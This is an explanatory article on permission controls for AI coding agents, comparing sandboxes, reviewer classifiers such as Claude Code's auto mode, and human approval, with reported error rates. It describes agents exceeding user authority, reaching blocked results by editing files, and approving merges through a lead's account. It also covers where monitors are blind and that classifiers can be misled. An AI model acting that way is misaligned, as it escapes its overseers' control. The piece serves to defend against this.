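Writing rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, avoids some of the problems with command text. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that such rules add little protection if people avoid making a decision. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved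 most of the unwanted actions when the prompts appeared.

That group blocked unwanted actions 20 percentage points less often than people who had to approve every action, even though it saw fewer prompts (10.9 versus 18). The tasks were everyday ones, such as email and purchases, so developers might choose stricter rules for code.

### Asking only at the edge of the sandbox

In a sandbox, the agent can edit the project and run its tests without asking, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's operating-system sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though the reduction may differ at other companies.

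Cursor reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure can't be used to compare the effectiveness of Cursor's sandbox with that of Anthropic's, because Cursor counted stops, Anthropic counted prompts, and their users may have started with different rules. Neither number measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

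A classifier can handle many of the remaining requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a Codex feature in which a separate agent reviews each request to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the outcomes were:

- 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7.
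- After 4 of the rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The approval rates, 99% for the reviewer and 93% for people, are poor measures of how often either makes mistakes. On artificial test cases, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it.

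The main weakness of this approach is that nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, such as a harmful change to the shop's login page, until someone reads the diff.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode also uses a classifier, but works with or without a sandbox. It has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings.

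Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a classifier check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project without one, because a developer can review those edits later through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The user's allow rules apply first, but auto mode ignores any that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code execution.

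The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. This means it also lacks some useful facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier can't check whether the agent chose the right one. Anthropic has since given the classifier some information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

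The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, run untrusted code, search for credentials, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. In one case based on a real incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

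When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

### What gets past the classifier

Each check has up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no judgement errs on the side of blocking, and if it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

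| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The miss rate of 17% corresponds to the catch rate of about 83% that Anthropic reported in May. The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

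Out of 100 overeager actions, then, the classifier would block about 83 and let 17 run. The harm from those 17 depends on the sandbox. If it stopped 70% of them, for example by blocking writes outside the project or connections to unapproved addresses, about five would remain. Without a sandbox, all 17 could take effect.

False alarms could still outnumber correct blocks, because harmless actions are much more common. If an agent took 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 of the harmless actions and correctly block about 8 of the overeager ones. This is tolerable if the agent only has to make another attempt after a false alarm. Other companies may see more false alarms at first, because by default the classifier trusts only the working directory and the project's own remote repositories.

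*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found much higher error rates. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions tested were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

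The test shows that auto mode gives much less protection when the user's request is vague. Its numbers are compatible with Anthropic's, because the tasks were designed to be hard and ordinary requests are usually clearer. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since the test in April.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or habits could explain part of the gap.

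Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits because a classifier's output can vary. He also points out that, by default, auto mode lets the agent install packages a project already lists, even if the project doesn't specify exact versions.

### The case for human review

A person's main advantage over a classifier is knowing what they meant. In most of the wrongly approved actions Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistakenly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. If asked, the user could have said immediately whether they meant that.

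People also seem to review a plan for the whole job more carefully than a single command. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted, so this doesn't prove that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

Relying on human review can lead people to remove other protections. A developer who has to answer a prompt every few minutes may turn off all checks, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. Prompts also hold up an agent that could otherwise work overnight.

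Even so, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to check each one, but the result with 1,053 testers is a reason not to rely on that review alone.

### A graded scheme

A developer can combine these methods by asking how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. For the shop, the scheme might be:

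| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the project and installed packages | No approval needed |
| Edit the code and run the tests | No approval needed inside the sandbox |
| Download a new package or contact a new site | A classifier, or a person if the classifier objects |
| Change Git hooks or the agent's own settings | A person |
| Deploy the shop, publish a package, delete data or use a real credential | A person, every time |

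The agent can read files without approval only if the sandbox policy permits access to them. Deletion needs approval mainly when nobody can restore the data. If the agent deletes a source file that is saved in Git, the developer can easily get it back.

This order roughly matches what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights or access to sensitive data.

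*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar scheme in a system for scientific computing. By default, agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, where they could change their own permissions. They always need approval to submit a job to the computing system, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

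Checking a sample of approved actions for mistakes would be a better way to decide when to loosen the limits than counting how often people approve requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a proposal to let a type of action run automatically once people approve it unchanged about 95% of the time, while irreversible or very damaging actions would always need approval. The threshold comes from one practitioner's article, and nobody has measured whether it works. Claude Code's prompts as a whole would already pass it, with 97% approved, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

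Approval also has to come from an account that the agent can't use. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up where someone other than the author had to approve each code change. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.
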